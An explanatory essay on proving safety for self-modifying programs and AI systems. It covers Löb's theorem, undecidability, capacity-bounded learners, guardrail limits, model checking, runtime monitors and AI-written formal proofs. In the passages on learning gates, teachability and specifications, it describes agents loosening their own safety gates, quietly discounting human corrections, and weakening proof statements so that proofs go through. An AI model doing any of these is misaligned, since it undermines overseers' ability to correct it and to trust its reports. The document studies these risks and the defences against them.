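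Nobody would want this controller, but useful controllers can also be impossible to verify in practice. A neural network may brake well but be too large for any verifier to finish checking. If a program adopts only rewrites it can prove safe and never finds a proof, it keeps its first version forever, so it stays safe but doesn't improve.

### Trusting a successor that uses the same logic

A program can safely replace its checker with a faster one that accepts only proofs valid in T. T can usually prove that the new checker has this property, so the rule "no change without a proof in T" still holds after the replacement. Anyone who trusts T can conclude that all later versions are safe. However, the program can never move to a stronger proof system under this rule. For example, it could not add the axiom that T is consistent, which would let it approve the odd controller above.

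In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a more ambitious agent, which treats building a successor like any other action. It must prove that what the successor does will be *safe*, and not merely that the successor will have proofs. If the successor builds another agent in the same way, and so on, the agent "tiles" itself, in the terminology of *Tiling Agents*, an introductory entry on the subject. The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

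If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

In other words, T can vouch for its own reliability about P only when it can already prove P. This defeats the agent in four steps:

1. The successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
2. Before building the successor, the agent must prove in T that any action the successor takes will be safe.
3. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
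4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it can already prove safe.

The agent would therefore have to check the successor's possible actions one by one in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can handle situations the agent has not foreseen. Adding the missing statement to T for every b would be worse if the statement also covered the enlarged system's own proofs, because by Löb's theorem that system would then prove every action safe, including driving into the wall.

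The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Reasoning inside T, assume that T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, so T proves P. By the supposition, P is true. T therefore proves "if T proves L, then P", which is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and therefore P. Setting P to "0 = 1" gives Gödel's second theorem, since a system that proved its own consistency would then prove 0 = 1.

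Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares analysed the problem further in 2014 and discussed partial solutions. One is to have each generation use a weaker system than its parent. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄. But after five rewrites the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve another successor this way, so the number of rewrites is fixed at the start.

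Making the chain of trust endless causes a different failure, the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent must press a button at some point. If it can prove that its successor will ensure the button gets pressed, it may leave the button unpressed. If every later agent reasons the same way, nobody ever presses the button. No agent does anything forbidden, so every safety property holds, but the liveness property "someone presses the button" fails.

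Another approach keeps the same system in every generation but weakens the conclusion. The agent proves only that it will stay safe for κ more steps, where κ stands for an unspecified whole number. If a successor proves safety for κ steps, the agent may infer safety for κ − 1 steps. Adding its own safe step brings the total back to κ, so the same argument works in every generation. Löb's theorem does not apply because the inferred statement is always slightly weaker than the proved one. However, the agent cannot prove within its own system that it will be safe forever.

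Interest has since moved towards agents that assign probabilities instead of requiring proofs. In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for work on these problems, one researcher reports losing interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. A probabilistic guarantee would have to limit how much the chance of error adds up over many generations, as with the robots in random wind.

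### What no algorithm can decide

A checker that refuses some safe programs is a compromise, because no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it is safe. For any program M, one can build a controller that drives safely while it runs M in the background, one step at a time, and drives into a wall if M ever stops. This controller is safe exactly when M never stops. An algorithm that could decide safety for every controller could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this to every property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

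Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. Let Φ be the rule that turns each program into its next version. The theorem assumes that

- programs that compute the same function have next versions that compute the same function;
- at least one program has the property P and loses it;
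- a program that never gives an output lacks P, and so does its next version.

A program is *stable* if it and its next version both have P or both lack it. The first assumption implies that stability depends only on what the program computes. The other two imply that some programs are stable and some are not. Rice's theorem then implies that no algorithm can decide which programs are stable.

Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that, even if a program is known to have P, no algorithm can decide whether the next version will have it unless the system has stopped changing what it computes, does not follow from the theorem. In the paper's example, P means giving an output for every input, and Φ removes the outputs for all inputs except 0. Every program that has P therefore loses it, so the answer for such a program is always "no". The undecidable question in this example is whether the program had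 P in the first place.

If a program may rewrite itself into any other program, no algorithm can decide in general whether it will stay safe. A safe controller can store any other program as data and install it at the next step. Deciding whether the system will still be safe after that step requires deciding whether an arbitrary program is safe, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible in general.

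But neither theorem prevents proofs about particular systems. Suppose a program rewrites its controller every day so that it starts braking 1 m earlier than before. The function it computes changes every day, but a one-line induction proves that every version is safe if the first one is. The theorems also allow a checker that answers "proved" or "not proved" and rejects the change if the answer is "not proved". Such a checker never approves an unsafe program if its axioms are true, but it also rejects some safe programs, so it doesn't decide whether a program is safe.

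Gumbau Mezquita accepts much of this. The paper notes that the theorem may not apply if the system can choose only from a small, fixed set of changes. It also describes systems that must attach a proof to each action, which rules out safe actions whose proofs are too complex. The remaining disagreement is over whether a system with such limits still counts as general. Gumbau Mezquita calls a system general only if it can modify itself without restriction, so the conflict between safety and generality is partly a matter of definition.

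The same paper argues that having one AI supervise another does not solve the problem. A supervisor able to judge everything a general system might do would itself have to be general, so it would need supervision too. A fixed proof checker avoids this regress because it only checks the proof the program supplies and doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

### Building only from parts that halt

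Engineers can avoid the undecidability that comes with arbitrary programs by restricting what they build. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose starting from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and operations that provably preserve it. Any system built from these then has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. The proposal also requires every system to halt. An ordinary neural network does, because it performs a fixed number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, for each input.

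If a network always halts and takes L-bit inputs, testing all 2^L inputs shows whether its outputs are acceptable. Even 64-bit inputs have 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, so Melo and colleagues recommend a filter instead. A *judge* function checks each output, and if the output fails, the system returns a standard output that is known to pass. The combined system's output therefore always passes the check, whatever the network does.

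This is a safety filter, and it works only if an acceptable output always exists. The braking car has none when it is 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, so the judge must keep the state inside the viability kernel, not just the constraint set. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. A controller meant to run for years cannot halt permanently, so the halting requirement has to apply to each decision.

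Gumbau Mezquita replies that finiteness does not remove the problem. An algorithm can check any one finite system, though it may take far too long, as with the roughly 10⁴⁴ positions of chess. But no algorithm can decide in general whether a logical statement holds in *all* finite structures, as Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a self-modifying system might turn into any finite configuration, so its guarantee would have to cover them all.

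This is a sound objection to checking finite systems after they are built, but it doesn't address the proposal to build them only from approved parts. If every rewrite uses only approved operations, the system never leaves the set of programs that have the property, so nobody has to certify other programs. The filter also works for any network that halts, including a newly rewritten one, provided the rewrite cannot remove or alter the filter.

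### Staying able to learn

A program can also damage its own ability to learn. Wang and colleagues studied this in programs that learn to classify examples and can change the family of rules they choose from. They measure a family's capacity by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For points on a line, classifiers based on the sign of a polynomial of degree d have VC dimension d + 1. With degree 30, they can fit any labels, even random ones, on 31 different points, so a perfect fit to 31 examples is no evidence that the classifier will label the next one correctly.

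A family is *learnable* if enough random examples bring the learner's error close to the lowest possible in the family, with high probability and whatever the source of the examples. A fixed family is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Wang and colleagues extend this result to self-modifying learners, showing that such a learner keeps this guarantee exactly when the *union* of all the families it can reach by rewriting itself has finite VC dimension.

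The first version of the paper, from October 2025, required only that each reachable family have bounded VC dimension. This is not enough, because a learner could hold one rule at a time but be able to rewrite it into any other. Each of its families would contain a single rule and have VC dimension 0, yet together they would contain every possible rule. The current version therefore requires the union of the reachable families to have bounded VC dimension.

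Wang and colleagues propose a *two-gate* rule for staying within the bound. The first gate limits capacity by requiring any new family to lie within a reference family chosen in advance. The second requires the error on separate validation data to fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error and τ is the required improvement in true error. If ε is 0.03 and τ is 0.02, a change that lowers the measured error from 0.30 to 0.22 just passes. The true error was at least 0.27 before the change and is at most 0.25 after it, so it has fallen by at least 0.02.

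The learner can therefore accept only a limited number of changes. If the true error starts at 0.30 and the best rule in the reference family has an error of 0.10, the learner can accept at most ten. It may reuse the same validation data for all of them, because ε covers the whole reference family at once.

The first version also included two small simulations on artificial data, neither of which involved an agent that edits its own code. In one, a learner with 150 training examples and 60 validation examples could raise the degree of its polynomials step by step up to 30. The comparison included the two-gate rule and a rule that accepted any increase in capacity as long as the training error did not rise. The capacity limit was 31, so if capacity is the degree plus one, the capacity gate never rejected anything and only the validation gate mattered. The formula for ε contains an unspecified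 constant, which the simulation set to 0.1. A constant of 1 would have required the error rate to fall by about 1.5, which is impossible, so the rule would have rejected every change. The other simulation kept the family of rules fixed and compared training with a limited total step size against training for 50,000 steps.

The theorem assumes that examples come independently from a source that never changes, but an agent's actions usually affect what it sees next. It is also a worst-case result. Wang and colleagues do not dispute that large neural networks often learn well despite their enormous capacity. They argue only that a learner whose capacity can grow without limit has no general guarantee of learning well. Learnability also does not ensure safety, since a program can learn a harmful task well.

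The two-gate rule also depends on the gates staying intact, because an agent that can edit them may loosen them to gain utility. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or allowing only edits to the gates that preserve the capacity bound, but they do not claim to have solved the problem of keeping the gates secure.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a self-modifying agent must remain *teachable*, meaning that human corrections can still change what it does in general. Their example is a learner that responds to both task rewards and corrections but keeps reducing the weight it gives to corrections. If each rewrite cut that weight by 10%, about 12% would remain after 20 rewrites, yet the agent might still pass every test of its current behaviour. Protecting teachability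 as an invariant therefore requires a state that includes the learning rule as well as the behaviour it has produced so far.

### What the NIST proof establishes

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt written to get around it. The proof concerns filters that block forbidden requests to an AI system, and the system does not modify itself. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

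The argument concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". For any n, this is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many of them and only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer. For a given n, a program can go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of such a statement, and then output the prompt x. Writing n into this program takes about log₂ n bits, and the rest has a fixed length. For n = 1,000,000, that is 20 bits plus perhaps a few thousand. If the search succeeded, a program much shorter than a million bits would output x, so the proved statement would be false. A sound checker therefore never accepts a proof of such a statement once n is large enough, although infinitely many of them are true.

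So there are facts about forbidden prompts that no checker can verify. But these facts concern the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without computing that length. Directly after the theorem, Vassilev states that some harmful prompts will therefore get past any policy, but does not derive this claim from the theorem. A filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, as is one that accepts only ten approved questions. Both are nearly useless, but the proof doesn't exclude them because it doesn't require a filter to let through enough harmless prompts. A theorem about real guardrails would need that condition.

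A second theorem covers systems that limit prompt length, but it has the same gap. The limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of forbidden prompts exists in principle, though it would be far too long to store.

Based on the proof, NIST recommends continually searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to recover quickly when one fails. This advice is sensible, but experiments support it better than the proof does. BarrierSteer, for example, stopped all the fixed attacks on one model but fewer than half of the adaptive ones.

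### Rewriting under tests

Systems that modify their own code today mostly rely on tests. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes earlier coding agents that edit their own codebases and grow a tree of versions, extending the branches that score best on a programming benchmark. This approach needs no proofs, so it can adopt useful changes that nobody could prove beneficial. However, the paper reports that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement. The paper's own design, presented as an approximation of an optimal self-improving machine, is instead based on the idea of a biological *clade*, an ancestor together with all its descendants.

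Tests can also let harmful changes through, and repeated rewriting makes this more likely. A new version that fails on 1% of tasks has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 tasks in a random sample. If the system tries 100 such versions, each on a new sample, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. A valid proof doesn't become less reliable when the system makes more attempts.

Gumbau Mezquita gives an extreme case in which the number of tests grows by one with every rewrite. Each version answers all the current tests correctly and everything else wrongly, so every version passes but is unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that this is unlikely to happen by accident. The construction works against any verifier that checks only a finite number of outputs, but not against one that can prove facts about the code.

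Engineers can combine proofs and tests by choosing which properties to prove. A coding agent might rewrite its prompts and tools freely, subject to tests, while a runtime that it can't modify uses a solver to check every change to the agent's permissions, as OpenShell's policy prover does. If the runtime enforces the policy correctly, the permissions stay within their limit however the agent's code changes, but the quality of the agent's work isn't guaranteed.

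## The same guarantee sought by model checking, software proof and testing

Software engineers who need a safety guarantee seldom use barrier functions or viability kernels. Instead, they search a program's states by computer, add a monitor that can take over, prove theorems about the code, or run many tests. Any of these methods can address whether a braking controller will ever let a vehicle hit a wall, but the answers differ in what they cover and what can make them wrong.

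### Checking every state

The car on the grid had whole-number distances d and speeds v, with a top speed of 4. At each step it kept its speed or lowered it by 1, then moved forward by the new speed. If it brakes at every step, it covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 before it stops, so its viability kernel is

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

Suppose the controller keeps the car's speed constant if d ≥ v(v + 1)/2 and brakes otherwise. The condition ensures that the car is still in the kernel after a step at constant speed.

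*Model checking* explores every state that a model can reach. From distance 20 and speed 4, written (20, 4), the car passes through (16, 4), (12, 4), (8, 4), (5, 3), (3, 2), (1, 2) and (0, 1), then stops at (0, 0). The last state leads only to itself, so the car can reach only these nine states, none of which is past the wall. If a programming error lets the car keep its speed whenever the next position is still in front of the wall, the checker returns a *counterexample*, a run with distances 20, 16, 12, 8, 4, 0 and −3. Returning a counterexample is a practical advantage over searching for a barrier, because a failed search may mean only that the search was too narrow.

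The number of states is the main obstacle. Two 32-bit variables have 2⁶⁴ combinations, so model checkers usually encode the problem as a formula for a solver. The simplest version, *bounded* model checking, looks for a crash within n steps of the start. A car with no brakes that starts at distance 1,000 and speed 1 would pass a check of 1,000 steps and hit the wall on step 1,001.

The solver can instead prove safety for all time by checking single steps. Given the kernel as an inductive invariant, it searches for a state inside the kernel whose successor lies outside, and proves that there is none at any distance. But if the engineer supplies only the constraint d ≥ 0, the solver finds (0, 2), from which even braking takes the car past the wall. The car never reaches this state, but the check includes it because it satisfies d ≥ 0.

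With *k-induction*, the engineer may not need to find the stronger condition. The method requires that the first k states of every run be safe, and that any k consecutive safe states lead to another safe one. With k = 3, the solver still finds a counterexample, in which the safe states (5, 4), (2, 3) and (0, 2) are followed by a crash. With k = 4, it finds none, because under this controller a car outside the kernel passes through at most three safe states before it crashes.

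Sometimes no k is enough. Suppose the car has a service mode that disables the brakes, and no command can switch it on. A car in service mode at speed 1 and distance k − 1 goes through k safe states and then crashes, so the proof fails for every k. The engineer has to add "service mode is off" to the property, and so again has to find an invariant.

### Shields and backup controllers

A *shield* applies this kind of analysis to a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The designer models only the part of the world that matters for safety, computes the kernel, and restricts the learner to actions that keep the system in it. From distance 6 and speed 3, an untrained learner that brakes or keeps its speed with equal probability would hit the wall in 61% of runs without the shield and in none with it, including its first.

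A shield can remove unsafe actions before the learner chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. If the shield always brakes for the learner, the learner may never discover that keeping its speed near the wall is dangerous, so the shield has to stay in place after training. The shield also depends entirely on its model. If the road can be wet but the model omits this, the list of permitted actions will be wrong in the states where safety depends on it.

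*Runtime assurance* needs no analysis of the main controller. A monitor watches the car and hands control to a simple, trusted backup controller while the backup can still keep the car safe. The best-known design, Simplex, dates from the 1990s. Unlike a barrier filter, which corrects the input slightly, the backup takes over completely.

The monitor must allow for the worst that the main controller can do before the next check. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, its brakes give 5 m/s², and the main controller could accelerate at 3 m/s². With a check every 0.1 seconds, the car could cover 2 m and reach 20.3 m/s before the backup takes over, and would then need 41.2 m to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch at 43.2 m instead of the 40 m needed for braking alone. With one check a second, it has to switch at 74.4 m.

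The horizon is unbounded because the backup can stop the car and keep it parked. Many monitors for language-model agents lack such a backup. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls runtime monitoring the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production, but finds that its guarantees cover only one step or a short horizon. The survey also cites a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. The booking agent described earlier had the same problem, because refusing every action after the customer has paid leaves them without a ticket.

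### What ten thousand safe runs show

Testing needs no model. An engineer runs the car towards the wall n times and counts the crashes. If each run independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn reaches ln 20, which is very nearly 3. After n runs without a failure, the engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that

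p ≤ 3/n.

If a system completes n independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. For 10,000 runs the bound is 0.0003, so a fleet of cars that brakes for obstacles a million times a day could still have 300 crashes a day, consistent with that result. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion would take 3 billion runs without a crash. A single failure in n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

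The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. Ten thousand runs on dry asphalt provide no bound for ice. It also applies only to the version tested, which is a serious limit for adaptive systems. If a controller updates itself after every 1,000 runs, no version gets enough runs to bring the bound below 0.003, unless the engineer can show that the updates don't matter.

A test on a real road, however, includes the real brakes, tyres and sensors, along with any fault that nobody thought to model. The table compares the methods on the wall example.

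| Method | Needs | Returns | Horizon | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier or viability kernel | Equations of motion and limits on disturbances | A safe set and the inputs that preserve it | Unbounded | The real brakes are weaker than the model's |
| Model checking | A model of car and controller, usually finite | A proof or a run that crashes | Unbounded if it covers every reachable state, otherwise n steps | Too many states, or too coarse a model |
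| k-induction | The same model, written as formulas | A proof, a crash or no answer | Unbounded | Unreachable states block the proof |
| Shield | A small model of what affects safety | The permitted actions in each state | Unbounded | The model leaves out a hazard |
| Runtime assurance | A monitor and a trusted backup | A switch to the backup | Unbounded if the backup can stay safe | The monitor switches too late |
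| Software proof | The program and a model of the processor | A theorem about every input | Unbounded | The theorem omits what matters |
| Statistical testing | The car or a simulator, and realistic runs | An upper limit on the failure rate | One run | The tests miss a rare condition |

### Why code is easier than a car

An inductive invariant plays the same role for code as a barrier does for a moving system. For the car on the grid, let h = d − v(v − 1)/2. The proof shows that if h is non-negative before a step, it is non-negative afterwards.

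Nagumo's theorem requires a check only where h = 0, but a program's state changes in steps, so h can go from positive to negative without ever equaling 0. At distance 9 and speed 4, for example, h is 3, and one step at the same speed would take it to −1. A proof about code therefore has to cover every state in the safe set. Solvers can often check all these states together, because each step of a program can be written as a formula.

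The greater advantage of code is that its model can be exact. The processor's specification defines what every instruction does to every bit, so two processors of the same type that start with the same memory and receive the same input will do the same thing unless the hardware malfunctions. The figure of 5 m/s² for the brakes comes from measurements on particular roads with particular tyres, and even cars of the same type will stop at slightly different places.

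An exact model can also reveal errors that an idealised one misses. Suppose a program measures speed in millimetres per second and computes the stopping distance v²/2a with 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. At 46,341 mm/s, or 167 km/h, v² is too large and wraps round to a negative number. The program calculates a stopping distance of −215 m instead of 215 m, and does not brake. A proof that treats v as a number with no size limit would miss this error, but an attempted proof about the compiled code would fail at that speed and expose it.

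### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, such proofs took too much work to be practical for nearly all software. The classic example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Langley (2026) recounts in *We have proof automation now* that its engineers spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on design and implementation, and wrote more than twenty lines of proof for every line of C.

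In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the startup Theorem published proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents them as evidence that language models can now do work that used to take experts years. The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program generated inputs and check for crashes. A fuzz test already defines what counts as a failure, so the researchers could prove that no input causes a crash, where testing had shown only that none had occurred so far.

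EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library. The proofs show that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

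OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) mentions a billion lines, but the lower figure fits the 239 entry points better, since 600,000 lines for each would total 143 million. No person could read either amount, but nobody needs to if the checker works.

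OpenNET reports that while attempting the proofs, Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In control terms, each bug was a state from which some input drove the program out of its constraint set, and years of random testing had not produced that input.

The proofs are about a model of a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and all library code built in. They do not cover errors from multiple threads, libraries loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware. They also cover only the tested entry points, so a library may have other bugs. Anthropic released specifications for some targets that it could not prove.

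Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a more complicated version of the standard C library called glibc. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a proof for a complete x86 program with glibc. This is considerably harder, because the routine that compares two strings has 14 instructions and 4 branches in the simpler library, while the version that glibc selects on the tested processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

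Leip's theorem assumes one specific processor, a kernel that always grants the program's memory requests, and no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, before its main part begins, but limits what the program may do in that case. Someone told only that the program was "formally verified" would probably not expect this.

### The theorem still has to be the right one

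In December 2025, Kleppmann (2025) wrote in *Prediction* that formal verification was uncommon in industry, even for medical devices and aircraft, and forecast that AI would make it mainstream. Keles thinks this has now happened. In November 2026, for example, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) reported in *AlphaProof Code* proofs about the machine code of the Signal messaging protocol, including a proof that two people's messages stay secret even if an attacker later obtains their keys. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model.

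People now have to get those 26,000 lines right. Langley notes that once a statement is correct, the contents of its proof hardly matter, as long as a proof exists. But a wrong statement can also have a valid proof. Suppose the braking program stores its distance as an *unsigned* integer, which cannot be negative. Then "d ≥ 0 at all times" is true of every controller, including one that never brakes. When the car reaches the wall, the stored distance wraps round to about 4 billion.

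Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a real case in which a language model was translating mathematics into formal statements. The model was given the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45) and formalized it with x as a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal statement was vacuously true and therefore provable. They warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken statements in this way instead of reporting the bug.

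Errors of this kind are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which model-written specifications of existing systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code. In another study, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that translations from ordinary language into formal rules are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in specifications needing experts, but the figures come from other researchers.

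One defence is to test the specification. Anthropic's project also produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a written description of how the standard interpreter, CPython, behaves. Comparing the new interpreter with CPython itself helps check that description. On 1.7 million random programs, the two agreed in 99.95% of cases. The other 850 or so were known edge cases.

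Parts of a system can also fall outside the theorem. *Who watches the watchers* describes two bugs in a compression library whose compression and decompression had been proved correct. One was in the code that reads the archive's headers, which no proof covered. The other was in the runtime of the Lean language, which every proof about a running Lean program assumes is correct. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the match between the verified model and the implemented system among the main tests of evidence from proofs.

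Keles objects to the phrase "formally verified software". Anyone can confirm a bug report by reproducing the bug, but a reader who hears that a program is verified has to know which properties the proof covers and what it assumes. When proofs took years, the researchers' reputations gave some assurance that they had chosen meaningful properties. Now that a proof can take days, that assurance is gone, and Keles wants every claim of verification to state the property, the assumptions and the trusted code. Proving facts about compiled programs instead of source code helps a little, because compiler bugs no longer matter, but the proof still relies on a large model of the processor and operating system.

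### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and co-authors including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed extending this approach from software to AI systems that act in the world. They call the result *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check. For the braking car, the world model is the equations of motion, the safety specification is d ≥ 0, and the verifier's proof is the calculation that a car in the kernel can always stop.

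The most common objection concerns the world model. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. A commenter replies that the Standard Model of particle physics does supply complete laws for everyday matter. This is true, but nobody can measure the position of every atom in a brake disc or compute how the atoms will move, so the braking rate still has to come from experiments.

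The model used in a safety proof only has to include everything that could happen. If the brakes deliver between 4 and 6 m/s², a proof for every value in that range is valid without an exact theory of friction. The proof must then allow the car 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, instead of the 40 m it would need at 5 m/s². If the range has to include ice, at 1 m/s², the proof must allow 200 m. This is inconvenient for a car, but for an AI that gives medical advice or trades on a market, nobody knows how to draw up a range that covers everything that could happen and still lets the AI do anything useful.

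Critics also cite the halting problem. The commenter answers that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design systems they can verify. The same answer worked for programs that rewrite themselves, and it is sound as long as systems designed this way can compete with those that aren't.

The specification is harder to defend in general, since nobody has a formula for "harmless". Supporters of formal methods therefore often point to narrower targets, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens or a computer that provably cannot be logged into without the right credentials. The second is close to what the library proofs already establish. The first depends on the list of pathogens, because a machine that provably cannot make any listed sequence may still make a dangerous unlisted variant.

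Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt to build the tools for this. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the programme's theoretical work as designing languages for world models, specifications, neural-network controllers and proof certificates. Several of the projects have closed, including one on the core mathematical representation and another on a learning theory of AI safety. Others are still active, including an Oxford project on certifying AI agents and a Birmingham project on supermartingale certificates, the method that bounded a robot's chance of failure in random wind.

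The programme's stated aim is now for fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical software and the physical systems it controls. Its open funding call is for cybersecurity. The approach has an exact world model for software, so this is a sensible place to begin, but it leaves open the harder claim about AI acting in the physical world.

Formal methods might also protect the computers and software that AI systems run on. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes a study of whether they could do this meaningfully. A proof could show that no outside request can read a model's weights from a server. Such a proof would hold whatever the model computes, so it would provide no evidence about whether the model's outputs are safe.
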